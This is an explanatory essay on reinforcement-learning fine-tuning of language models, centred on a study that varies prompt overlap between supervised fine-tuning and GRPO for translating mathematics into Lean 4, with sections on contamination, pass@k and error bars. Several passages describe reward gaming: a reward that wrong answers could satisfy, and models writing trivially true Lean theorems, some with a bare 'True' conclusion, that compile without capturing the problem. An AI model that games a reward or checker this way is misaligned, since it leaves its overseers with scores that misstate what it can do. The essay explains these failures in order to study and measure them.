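# Prompt overlap in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models and how it distorts measured generalisation

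## The two training stages and the kinds of overlap between their data and the test

Large language models first learn to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. Developers then train them further on narrower tasks, usually in two stages for models that solve mathematics or programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to prompts, where a prompt is the question or instruction without its answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and the training algorithm updates it according to the reward those answers receive. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes SFT followed by RL as the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models.

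The prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) often come from the same collections, so the RL data may repeat questions from the SFT data. Either set may also contain questions from the test used to evaluate the model. Both kinds of repetition are called "overlap", although they distort different measurements.

RL can work without SFT, but it tends to work badly or start slowly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained one model with RL alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the final model, the company ran SFT on a few thousand examples before RL, then another round of each. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few graphics cards, Verma (2026) reports that the reward in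 the first RL run stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The model could not yet produce an answer that earned any reward, so RL had nothing to reinforce.

### One maths problem in both stages

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released with solutions written by people. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. One of the training problems, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, concerns Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in total? The written solution has two steps, 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. (The problem is easy for current models and serves here only as an illustration.)

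In SFT, the training data contain the question and the whole written solution. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the solution (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the question and the tokens before it. It minimises a loss, the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the solution. If the model gives "24" a probability of 0.5 after "48/2 =", that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. Training gives no credit for an equally good solution that is not in the data, such as 48 × 1.5 = 72.

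In RL, the model receives only the question and samples several answers, called rollouts. Suppose that five of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, 72, while two stop at 24 and one doubles where it should halve and gets 144. A short program compares each final answer with the stored reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this form of reward for problems with checkable answers. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The algorithm then makes the five successful rollouts more likely and the three failures less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, scores each rollout relative to the others for the same prompt. RL maximises the expected value of r(x, y), where y is the model's own answer to prompt x, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that RL started with.

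The written solution never enters the RL data. Only the reward program uses the number 72, and the model's update depends on it through the ones and zeros the program outputs. A rollout that computes 48 × 1.5 now gets full credit, but so does one that halves 48 to get 24 and then multiplies by three for no good reason. Cobbe and colleagues ran into the same problem when they labelled solutions by their final answers alone, because some solutions had reached the right number by flawed reasoning.

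The reward can also come from checks other than comparing two numbers. For programming problems, DeepSeek-AI ran the model's code against test cases. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, trained a model to translate mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean 4, a formal language that a computer can check. Their reward is zero if the Lean code fails to compile. If it compiles, a second language model compares it with a reference translation and scores it from 0 to 1. Here too, the reference goes only to the reward function, so the model being trained doesn't have it while generating.

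Because of this difference, two stages can share every prompt and still train on very different text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT and RL on one collection of maths problems. The SFT set with one correct solution per prompt had at most about 15,600 examples. RL generated eight rollouts per prompt, and an SFT set built to match its total number of rollouts had about 138,000 examples. They trained separate models with the two methods, though, so the study has no SFT–RL overlap in the sense that matters here, which requires a single model to go through SFT and then RL on the same question.

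### How much of the RL data repeats the SFT data

Su and colleagues define overlap as the fraction of RL prompts that also appeared in the SFT data:

overlap = |RL prompts ∩ SFT prompts| / |RL prompts|

A figure such as "30% overlap" is ambiguous without a denominator, because the same data can give quite different percentages. In one experiment, the SFT set has 20,000 prompts with answers and the RL set has about 16,000 prompts. In one condition the two sets share about 4,800 prompts, which is 30% of the RL set, 24% of the SFT set, and about 15% of all the distinct prompts in either set.

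For studying what happens during RL, it makes sense to divide the number of shared prompts by the size of the RL set, which gives the fraction of RL prompts that SFT already covered. If the SFT set were the denominator, the figure could never exceed 80% in this experiment, even when RL used no new prompts. With 1,000 RL prompts taken from an SFT set of 100,000, it would be only 1%, although every RL prompt would be a repeat.

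Overlap is also different from similarity. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove results about the two stages assuming that both draw their prompts from the same distribution. Two sets that satisfy this assumption can be identical, or they can have no prompts in common, as when someone shuffles a large collection and cuts it in half.

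Su and colleagues write that most published pipelines take their RL prompts from the same pool as the SFT data, or use identical data, without considering overlap. They give no count, but the claim fits what well-documented pipelines look like. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for RL with this kind of automatic check, describes selecting data for several stages from one large pool of prompts. All 9,500 prompts from No Robots, one of the pool's sources, went into SFT and were also available for preference tuning, an intermediate stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. This doesn't establish how much the later RL stage shared with SFT, but it shows how easily a common pool leads to repeats.

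### What a test score is meant to show

A question is held-out if no training stage of the experiment used it. If a model has trained on the clips problem and then answers 72, it may have learned to do arithmetic with words, or it may have learned that this text goes with 72, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Answering a held-out question correctly is generalisation in the narrow sense, and it is better evidence that the model has learned the general skill.

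Generalisation in a wider sense includes answering new questions from another field. Hou and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with RL, and its average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on maths tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on general reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

A test problem can overlap with the training data without being an exact copy. If the test contained the clips problem with 52 friends instead of 48, the model could solve it by following a memorised template. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a template or differ only on the surface, because this makes the score on held-out problems more meaningful. Information about the test can also leak through developers, who tend to keep the changes that suit a test if they check its score after every change. To guard against this, Lambert and colleagues used one group of tests during development and did not look at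 scores on another group until they had finished.

A model's answers vary from sample to sample, so a score also has to fix how many attempts count. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers succeeds. Evaluators normally draw more rollouts than k, say n, count the c successes, and work out the chance that a random choice of k from the n would include a success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the formula for one problem, which evaluators then average over all problems:

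pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If c = 2 of n = 8 rollouts on one problem succeed, pass@1 is 2/8, or 25%. For pass@4, 15 of the 70 ways to choose four rollouts out of eight contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Pass@8 is 100%, since all eight rollouts together include a success.

If the true success rate is 25%, pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If 25% is only the rate observed in a few rollouts, this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, and Chen and colleagues warn against using it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that there is no unbiased estimate of pass@k from fewer than k samples.

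The choice of k changes what the score measures. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem in exactly four of eight rollouts. Their pass@8 scores are 50% and 100%. Pass@1 is closer to a measure of reliability, while pass@k for large k is closer to a measure of the range of problems a model can solve at all. RL can move the two in opposite directions. In Verma's measurements, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

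Researchers measure RL's contribution by subtracting the model's score just before RL from its score afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 76.2 on GSM8K after SFT, 84.3 after preference tuning and 87.6 after RL, so the gain credited to RL is 3.3 points. Measured from the SFT model, the gain would be 11.4 points, but 8.1 of those came from preference tuning. Anything that affects the scores before and after RL unequally will change the gain credited to RL.

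Training reward is the average reward on the RL prompts during training, so it cannot by itself show success on anything else. In one of Verma's runs, for example, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on real evaluation questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The cause was a reward that wrong answers could satisfy, rather than repeated prompts.

### Three relations between the data sets

The clips problem can turn up in more than one place, and what goes wrong depends on which places those are.

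| Relation | Example | Numbers it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts and RL prompts | The clips problem is in both training sets | Training reward; the gain credited to RL |
| SFT or RL prompts and test questions | The clips problem is in a training set and in the test | Test score; through it, the gain credited to RL |
| Pre-training text and test questions | A web page with the solution is in the pre-training text, and the problem is in the test | Test score; sometimes the gain credited to RL |

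When the clips problem appears in both the SFT and RL data, SFT has already made answers ending in 72 more likely. The rollouts therefore earn reward from the start of RL, and the average training reward looks good whether or not the model has improved at anything else. Sharing prompts can also shrink the gain from RL. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, RL added almost nothing when all its prompts came from the SFT set. The test score still measures the model accurately in this case, but people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A team that reused all its prompts might decide that RL does not help with its task, when RL on fresh prompts would have helped.

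A test question in the fine-tuning data is a form of benchmark contamination, and it means the score may reflect recall rather than generalisation. The training stage in which the question appears affects the gain credited to RL. If it is only in the RL data, the score before RL is clean and any inflation is credited to RL. If it is in the SFT data, the score before RL is already too high, which can leave less room for RL to show a gain. Lambert and colleagues found a non-trivial amount of this contamination in a few open datasets.

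Contamination through pre-training text is harder to rule out, because researchers who start from someone else's model seldom have that text. A test they held out of their own experiment may have leaked years earlier. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they tested Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub. More than ten public GitHub repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site whose problems formed part of an existing benchmark. The researchers therefore wrote 164 new problems by hand, though they add that this does not guarantee that the problems are novel. Such a leak is present both before and after RL, so subtracting the earlier score from the later one may cancel some of its effect, but only to the extent that RL does not change how readily the model recalls the answers.

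SFT–RL overlap is different from test contamination. A model's SFT and RL data can overlap completely without containing any test questions, and they can have no overlap even when the RL data contains every test question. Removing test questions from a pool of prompts therefore doesn't prevent prompts from being reused between stages. Lambert and colleagues carefully removed test questions but still used the No Robots prompts in two stages.

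## The experiment that varied SFT–RL overlap from 0 to 100 per cent

In April 2026, Su and colleagues measured the effect of reusing prompts by training the same model several times and changing only the SFT–RL overlap. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to translate mathematics into Lean 4, with overlaps of 0%, 30% and 100%. RL made the model considerably better at 0% and 30% overlap, but made almost no difference at 100%.

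### Translating a problem into Lean

Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. A US school competition problem, which Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Mathesis*, asks for a proof that x + y = 8 if x and y are positive integers and 2ˣ · 3ʸ = 1296. One way to put this into Lean 4 is:

```
theorem sum_is_eight (x y : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
    (h : 2^x * 3^y = 1296) : x + y = 8 := by sorry
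```

The brackets introduce two natural numbers and three assumptions about them, and the claim follows the last single colon. "Sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so the compiler checks only that the statement is well formed, and the model never has to prove it.

A problem can have several correct translations. The version Yu and colleagues print omits the assumptions that x and y are positive, which is harmless because 1296 = 2⁴ · 3⁴ forces both to be 4. A translation ending in x * y = 8 would also compile, but it would be wrong.

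Su and colleagues tested their models on two sets of problems with Lean translations that people had written or checked. Gaokao-Formal, which Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduced in the published version of *Mathesis*, has 495 proof problems from China's college entrance exam. PutnamBench has 672 problems in Lean 4 from the Putnam, a North American competition for university students in which the median score is typically zero. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer such as a formula, so there is no theorem to state until someone supplies the answer. Su and colleagues print an example in which the question comes with its answer.

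(Most people use PutnamBench to test proving, which is a different task. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had proved all 672 statements by August 2026, but it started from the Lean statements that the models here had to write.)

### Six models and their training data

The experiment compares six versions of Qwen3-8B: the original model, one trained only with SFT, one trained only with RL using GRPO, and three trained with SFT followed by GRPO, one at each of the three levels of overlap. Su and colleagues switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and gave it the same instructions in SFT, RL and testing.

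The SFT data consist of 20,000 mathematical statements in ordinary language, each paired with its Lean translation, and SFT ran for two epochs. Su and colleagues drew on public collections, including Lean Workbook and HERALD, which pair Lean statements with ordinary language, and NuminaMath, a large set of competition problems. The GRPO stage ran for one epoch on about 16,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt, or about 128,000 rollouts in all.

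At 100% overlap, every GRPO prompt came from the SFT data, so the model had already trained twice on a correct translation of each one. At 30%, about 11,200 of the prompts were new, and at 0% all of them were. All three runs had the same number of GRPO prompts, so they used about the same amount of compute. But the 0% run covered more distinct problems over the two stages, and Su and colleagues did not verify that new and repeated prompts were equally hard.

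### A compiler and a judge

When the reward is computed, only rollouts that compile reach the judge, the language model Gemini Flash 3, which scores them against the reference translation. Its instructions reserve 1.0 for statements with identical meaning, 0.7 to 0.9 for differences that don't affect the meaning, and 0.3 to 0.6 for partly correct translations. Variable names don't matter. The judge receives the two Lean statements without the original problem, so a faithful translation can lose marks if the reference is wrong.

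Suppose that three of eight rollouts fail to compile and score 0, and the judge gives the other five 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The average reward is 3.2/8, or 0.4. GRPO then makes the three best rollouts more likely and the four worst less likely. The rollout that scored 0.4 has no effect because its reward equals the average.

For testing, Su and colleagues again drew eight rollouts per problem. They calculated compile pass@k, which counts a rollout as a success if it compiles, and semantic pass@k, which also requires a score of at least 0.7 from the same judge. In the example, five of the eight rollouts compile and three of those also have the right meaning, so compile pass@1 is 62.5% and semantic pass@1 is 37.5%. Both pass@8 scores are 100%.

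### What RL added at each level of overlap

Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in per cent.

| Training | Gaokao, compile | Gaokao, semantic | Putnam, compile | Putnam, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.9 / 40.2 | 10.2 / 19.4 | 11.3 / 29.3 | 3.3 / 7.7 |
| SFT only | 61.8 / 92.3 | 41.0 / 70.9 | 28.5 / 65.6 | 14.3 / 34.2 |
| GRPO only | 50.9 / 69.3 | 28.1 / 40.2 | 36.1 / 60.1 | 11.9 / 19.2 |
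| SFT, then GRPO, 0% overlap | 77.6 / 93.9 | 51.4 / 72.7 | 47.9 / 78.1 | 23.6 / 43.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO, 30% overlap | 76.4 / 92.9 | 48.6 / 70.7 | 46.4 / 71.9 | 22.9 / 38.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, 100% overlap | 62.9 / 92.7 | 40.6 / 69.9 | 29.1 / 65.3 | 14.7 / 34.8 |

On Gaokao-Formal, SFT alone raised semantic pass@1 from 10.2% to 41.0%. RL on new prompts then added 10.4 points, while RL on repeated prompts lowered the score by 0.4. On PutnamBench, RL added 9.3 points with new prompts and 0.4 with repeated ones. The model with 100% overlap scores within about a point of the SFT-only model in every column, which is why Su and colleagues call the RL stage effectively redundant at full overlap.

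RL can teach this task, since GRPO without SFT nearly tripled the original model's semantic pass@1 on Gaokao-Formal. On PutnamBench, the GRPO-only model's translations compiled more often than the SFT-only model's (36.1% against 28.5%), although fewer of them had the right meaning.

The benefit of new prompts also depends on the number of attempts. On Gaokao-Formal, the models with 0% and 100% overlap differ by 10.8 points in semantic accuracy with a single attempt, but by only 2.8 points with eight. The SFT-only model could already translate 70.9% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, and RL mostly made it succeed more consistently. On PutnamBench, the difference with eight attempts is still 8.2 points, so RL on new prompts also increased the number of problems the model could translate at all on that benchmark.

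### Which differences exceed sampling error

A different set of 495 exam problems would have given somewhat different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. If each of n questions is marked right or wrong and a model gets a fraction p right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

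The error is largest when p is one half. With 495 problems it is then √(0.5/495), or about 3.2 percentage points. A difference has to be about twice that size, 6.2 points, before it passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Applied to semantic pass@1, the same formula gives the standard errors in brackets:

| Difference in semantic pass@1 | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
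| 0% overlap minus SFT only | +10.4 (3.2) | +9.3 (2.1) |
| 0% minus 100% overlap | +10.8 (3.1) | +8.9 (2.1) |
| 30% minus 100% overlap | +8.0 (3.1) | +8.2 (2.1) |
| 0% minus 30% overlap | +2.8 (3.2) | +0.7 (2.3) |
| 100% overlap minus SFT only | −0.4 (3.1) | +0.4 (1.9) |

The advantage of 0% over 100% overlap is more than three standard errors on both tests, and 30% also clearly beats 100%. The difference between 0% and 30% is less than one standard error on both tests.

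These standard errors are probably too large, for two reasons. The formula treats each problem as a single right-or-wrong answer, but Su and colleagues averaged eight rollouts per problem, which removes much of the sampling noise. The formula also treats the two models' scores as independent, but both models translated the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores problem by problem and calculating the standard error from those differences.

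*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, where using both pairing and averaging reduces the difference two models need for significance at the 5% level from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Su and colleagues give only overall scores, so the standard error of a paired difference can only be estimated roughly. Miller has an example in which the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With eight rollouts on each of 495 such problems, the standard error is 1.6 points if the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 points if the correlation is 0.8. The 2.8-point advantage of 0% over 30% overlap on Gaokao-Formal would be 1.8 standard errors in the first case, which is below the significance threshold, and 2.3 in the second, which is above it. The data therefore don't settle whether 30% overlap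 is harmless.

The model with 0% overlap scores higher than the model with 30% in all eight comparisons in the results table. On PutnamBench compile pass@8, the gap is 6.2 points, or 2.6 standard errors even without pairing. Making eight comparisons raises the chance of finding a gap like this by luck, and the eight are not independent because they come from the same two models.

The true error could be larger because the problems in Gaokao-Formal are often split into sub-questions. If related sub-questions count as separate problems, the test has fewer than 495 independent questions. Miller finds that ignoring such groups can make a standard error up to three times too small, though that figure comes from a reading test with many questions about each passage.

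### One training run per condition

These calculations don't account for random variation between training runs. Su and colleagues trained each model once, which they list as a limitation. Repeating a run with another random seed would change things like the order of the prompts and the sampling of rollouts, and so produce a slightly different model.

The variation between repeated RL runs differs widely from study to study. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to locate items on a computer screen, ran GRPO three times from the same checkpoint, and accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points. In *QLPO* (2026), the standard deviation over three GRPO runs, averaged over five benchmarks, was 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for another. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a margin of ±0.02 over three runs for the level of performance that RL approaches. *Never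 Stop Thinking* (2026) reports much larger standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points over three GRPO runs, measured on small tests.

The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of a single run. If a single run in the overlap experiment had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as in the noisier of the two *QLPO* models, the 10.8-point difference between 0% and 100% overlap would be about 11 standard deviations, too large to be luck. If a single run's standard deviation were 6 points, the difference would be only 1.3 standard deviations. The overlap experiment uses larger tests and averages over eight rollouts, so a value closer to 0.7 seems more likely, but this is a guess.

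The SFT seed can also matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that three SFT runs differing only in seed spanned 7.7 points, more than the effect of any data or method change it tested. It estimates that confirming a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per condition. This variation would largely cancel out in the overlap experiment if all three RL runs started from the same SFT checkpoint.

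Two runs used mostly or entirely new prompts, and both ended well above the SFT-only model on both tests, which is something like a partial replication. But only one run supports the claim that full overlap removes the benefit, and a second test doesn't make up for that, because a bad run would do badly on both. The scores would be similar if RL had barely changed the model for some unrelated reason. Su and colleagues have evidence against this explanation, because update sizes and drift from the starting model followed broadly similar paths in all the runs.

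The SFT-only checkpoint, *xiaolesu/OsmosisProofling-SFT*, is public, so another group could repeat the GRPO stage several times from the same starting point. That would settle the question for this model with little compute. It would not show whether the effect occurs in other models, in other formal languages or with other amounts of data. Su and colleagues list all three as open questions, and they kept the sizes of the SFT and GRPO sets fixed.

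### Where 30% falls between the ends

If the model learned nothing from repeated prompts during RL and the same amount from every new prompt, its score at 30% overlap would lie on a straight line between its scores at 0% and 100%. For semantic pass@1 on Gaokao-Formal, that would be 51.4 − 0.3 × 10.8, or 48.2%. The actual score is 48.6%.

The other pass@1 scores are further above the line:

| Score at 30% overlap (pass@1) | Straight line | Observed |
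|---|---|---|
| Gaokao-Formal, semantic | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Gaokao-Formal, compile | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| PutnamBench, semantic | 20.9 | 22.9 |
| PutnamBench, compile | 42.3 | 46.4 |

This is weak evidence that a little overlap lowers scores less than proportionally. The largest deviation, 4.1 points, is less than two standard errors by the unpaired formula, and the pattern reverses with eight attempts, where all four pass@8 scores at 30% lie below the line by 0.6 to 2.4 points. If the effect is real, it may be because training on 11,200 new prompts gives most of the benefit of training on 16,000.

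These results fit either a straight line or a curve that stays flat up to 30% overlap and drops steeply somewhere after it. Su and colleagues describe accuracy as falling steadily with overlap, but acknowledge that three levels are too few to show the shape of the relationship and suggest adding levels such as 10%, 50% and 70%. A team with enough prompts for both stages can use separate prompts for each without extra computing, but the experiment offers little guidance for a team that has to reuse half of its prompts.

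### Statements that compile and are wrong

In every row of the results table, semantic accuracy is well below the compile rate. For example, one PutnamBench problem is to find how many regions n great circles in general position cut a sphere into (a great circle divides the sphere into equal halves). The prompt includes the answer, n² − n + 2. The reference translation takes more than 20 lines to define the circles, their position and the regions. One model left all of these out and wrote a theorem stating only that n² − n + 2 equals itself for every positive n.

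Lean accepts this because the statement is well formed and true. But it has nothing to do with circles or spheres, and the judge gave it 0.0. It would have received full marks if the reward had depended only on the compiler.

Wrong Lean statements that compile are easy to produce. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert mistakes into correct Lean statements, and about 56,000 of the 70,000 wrong statements compiled. Even a careful reader can miss some mistakes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks right on paper can mean something different in the code.

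On Gaokao-Formal, compile pass@1 exceeds semantic pass@1 by 20.8 points after SFT and by 26.2 points after RL with 0% overlap. The gap is 39.6 points for Kimina-7B, a specialised translation model that Su and colleagues tested for comparison, with 84.2% of its outputs compiling and 44.6% having the right meaning. By these figures, 53% of its compiling outputs are faithful (44.6/84.2), although Su and colleagues write that fewer than half of such a model's compiling outputs may be.

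A larger gap doesn't have to mean that a model has become more careless about meaning. As Su and colleagues point out, a model that compiles more often has more room for a gap. Dividing semantic pass@1 by compile pass@1 gives the share of compiling translations that the judge accepts, which avoids this problem:

| Training | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66% | 50% |
| GRPO only | 55% | 33% |
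| SFT, then GRPO, 0% overlap | 66% | 49% |
| SFT, then GRPO, 30% overlap | 64% | 49% |
| SFT, then GRPO, 100% overlap | 65% | 51% |

After SFT, RL hardly changed this share at any level of overlap. Nearly all of the semantic gain from new prompts therefore came from writing more Lean that compiles. The model may still have become somewhat better at capturing meaning, because the problems for which it first wrote valid Lean during RL are probably harder than the rest, which should lower the share.

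### The same judge for training and testing

Gemini Flash 3 supplied the reward during RL and also decided which translations passed the test. If RL taught the model to write statements that this judge accepts for bad reasons, the test score would rise too. Su and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not compare the judge's decisions with human judgements or a formal equivalence check.

Other judges make many mistakes. In the 2025 version of *Mathesis*, Yu and colleagues compared a plain language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3, with human labels on translations of Gaokao problems. DeepSeek-V3 accepted every translation that people had accepted, but only 73% of the translations it accepted were right. Two translation models sometimes wrote statements whose conclusion was simply "True", and some of these passed even Yu and colleagues' own, more elaborate semantic check. Wang and colleagues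 tested seven large general-purpose models as judges on their set of inserted errors, and the models were right in 74% to 83% of cases.

Those judges were given the problem in ordinary language and no reference translation, so their error rates may not apply to Gemini Flash 3. But if, in every condition, only 73% of the translations it accepted were right, semantic pass@1 on Gaokao-Formal would be about 37.5% at 0% overlap and 29.6% at 100%. The difference would shrink from 10.8 to 7.9 points, and the order would stay the same. The order could change only if the judge accepted wrong translations more often from some models than from others. RL could cause that, but then the share of compiling translations that the judge accepts would probably have gone up, and it didn't.

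The absolute scores are less reliable than the differences between them. On an earlier version of Gaokao-Formal with 488 problems, Yu and colleagues measured a compile rate of 50% for Kimina-7B, and only 21% of its outputs also passed their semantic check. Su and colleagues got 84.2% and 44.6%. Compile rates don't depend on the judge, so the two set-ups must differ in other ways as well. Su and colleagues also sampled from Kimina-7B at a lower temperature than from their own models, which makes its outputs less varied. They treat comparisons with outside models only as context.

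Compile rates are 14.7 points higher at 0% overlap than at 100% on Gaokao-Formal and 18.8 points higher on PutnamBench, differences of about five and seven standard errors. Because compile rates alone show the effect, the comparison between overlap levels doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy at test time.

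## How earlier training on a prompt changes what RL learns from it

In the overlap experiment, RL on prompts from the SFT data barely changed the model's performance. Su and colleagues suggest that the cause is reward saturation, where nearly all rollouts on a prompt already earn high rewards, so the rewards differ too little for the model to learn much. This explanation follows from how GRPO calculates its updates, and the size of the effect is easy to work out for pass/fail rewards.

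### From rewards to updates

GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for each prompt and gives every rollout an "advantage". In the algorithm's original form, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

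In the clips problem, five of eight rollouts were correct. The mean reward was 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. Now suppose that SFT on this problem had raised the number of successes to seven. Each success gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

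Eight failures also give eight zeros, and this is common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems, and it solved fewer than half of them at least once in 32 attempts.

With pass/fail rewards, then, a group teaches the model something only if it contains both successes and failures. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

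P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Aphale and Liu (2026) derive this result in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* and also prove that the variance of rewards within a group averages p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G.

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Average variance, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.079 |
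| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.079 |
| 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.017 |

If SFT raises the success rate on a prompt from 50% to 98%, the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes both successes and failures falls from 0.99 to 0.15. Doubling the number of rollouts takes about twice the compute and raises that chance only to 0.28.

These figures are for a single prompt. In a set of prompts with an average success rate of 50%, every prompt might be at 50%, so that almost every group is mixed, or the model might always solve half the prompts and never solve the rest, so that no group is mixed. The average reward alone therefore doesn't determine how much RL can still learn from a set of prompts, and putting an average success rate into the formula overstates the share of mixed groups whenever prompts differ in difficulty. Aphale and Liu do this for a programming model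 with an average success rate of 35% and calculate that only 3% of groups are uniform. But the model's pass@10 on the same problems was 84%, so 16% of groups of ten contain no success, and groups of eight must fail completely at least as often.

### Graded rewards and normalisation

The overlap experiment used a graded reward instead of pass/fail, so a group was uniform only if all eight scores were equal. Even on a prompt the model had practically mastered, the judge might give seven rollouts 1.0 and the eighth 0.9 because of a harmless difference.

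With the original formula, this group produces the same advantages as seven passes and one outright failure, +0.38 and −2.65. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Trivial differences, including inconsistencies in the judge's scoring, would then affect the update as strongly as real mistakes. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the advantages are +0.0125 and −0.0875, a tenth of their size with an outright failure. Saturation is then gradual, because the learning signal shrinks as the scores get closer together.

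Su and colleagues list reward normalisation as "disabled" in their training settings. This could mean that they switched off both steps, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, or only the division. GRPO software can treat the steps separately. inclusionAI's *grpo series*, the documentation of one training library, describes a separate setting for each step, and a variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing. If Su and colleagues switched off only the division, a saturated prompt has almost no effect on the model.

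If they also didn't subtract the mean, every rollout with a positive reward would become more likely, in proportion to its reward, so a saturated prompt would still produce updates. These would cancel out on average, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. But each update would push the model towards whichever answers it happened to sample, so saturated prompts would add noise to training instead of dropping out of it.

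### Do the training curves fit saturation?

The run with 30% overlap had the highest average training reward but scored lower on the tests than the run with 0% overlap, though the difference in test scores could be due to chance. This is roughly what one would expect if the model does better on prompts it has seen before, because familiar prompts would raise the average reward and leave fewer new ones to learn from.

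Su and colleagues add that the high reward on familiar prompts raises the baseline and so weakens the learning signal on the other 70%. In standard GRPO, however, the baseline for each prompt is the mean reward of its own group, so familiar prompts can't change the advantages on new ones. They can only take up places in the batch that new prompts could have had.

It is harder to explain why the run with 100% overlap did not have the highest reward. All three runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, so if SFT had already saturated the reward on its training prompts, the run that used only those prompts should have started well ahead. For example, if the SFT model averaged 0.8 on prompts from its training data and 0.5 on new ones, the starting rewards would be 0.50 at 0% overlap, 0.59 at 30% and 0.80 at 100%. If the reward on repeated prompts then stayed at 0.8, the 30% run could overtake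 the 100% run only by raising its reward on new prompts above 0.8.

RL probably didn't improve the model that much. On the test problems, the 30% run beat the SFT-only model by 15 to 18 percentage points in compile pass@1 and 8 to 9 in semantic pass@1. If the gain on new training prompts was similar, the SFT model's reward was at most about 0.1 to 0.2 higher on the prompts it had already trained on than on new ones. So either the repeated prompts were not close to saturation, or the new ones were also fairly close and the model still learned a good deal from them during RL.

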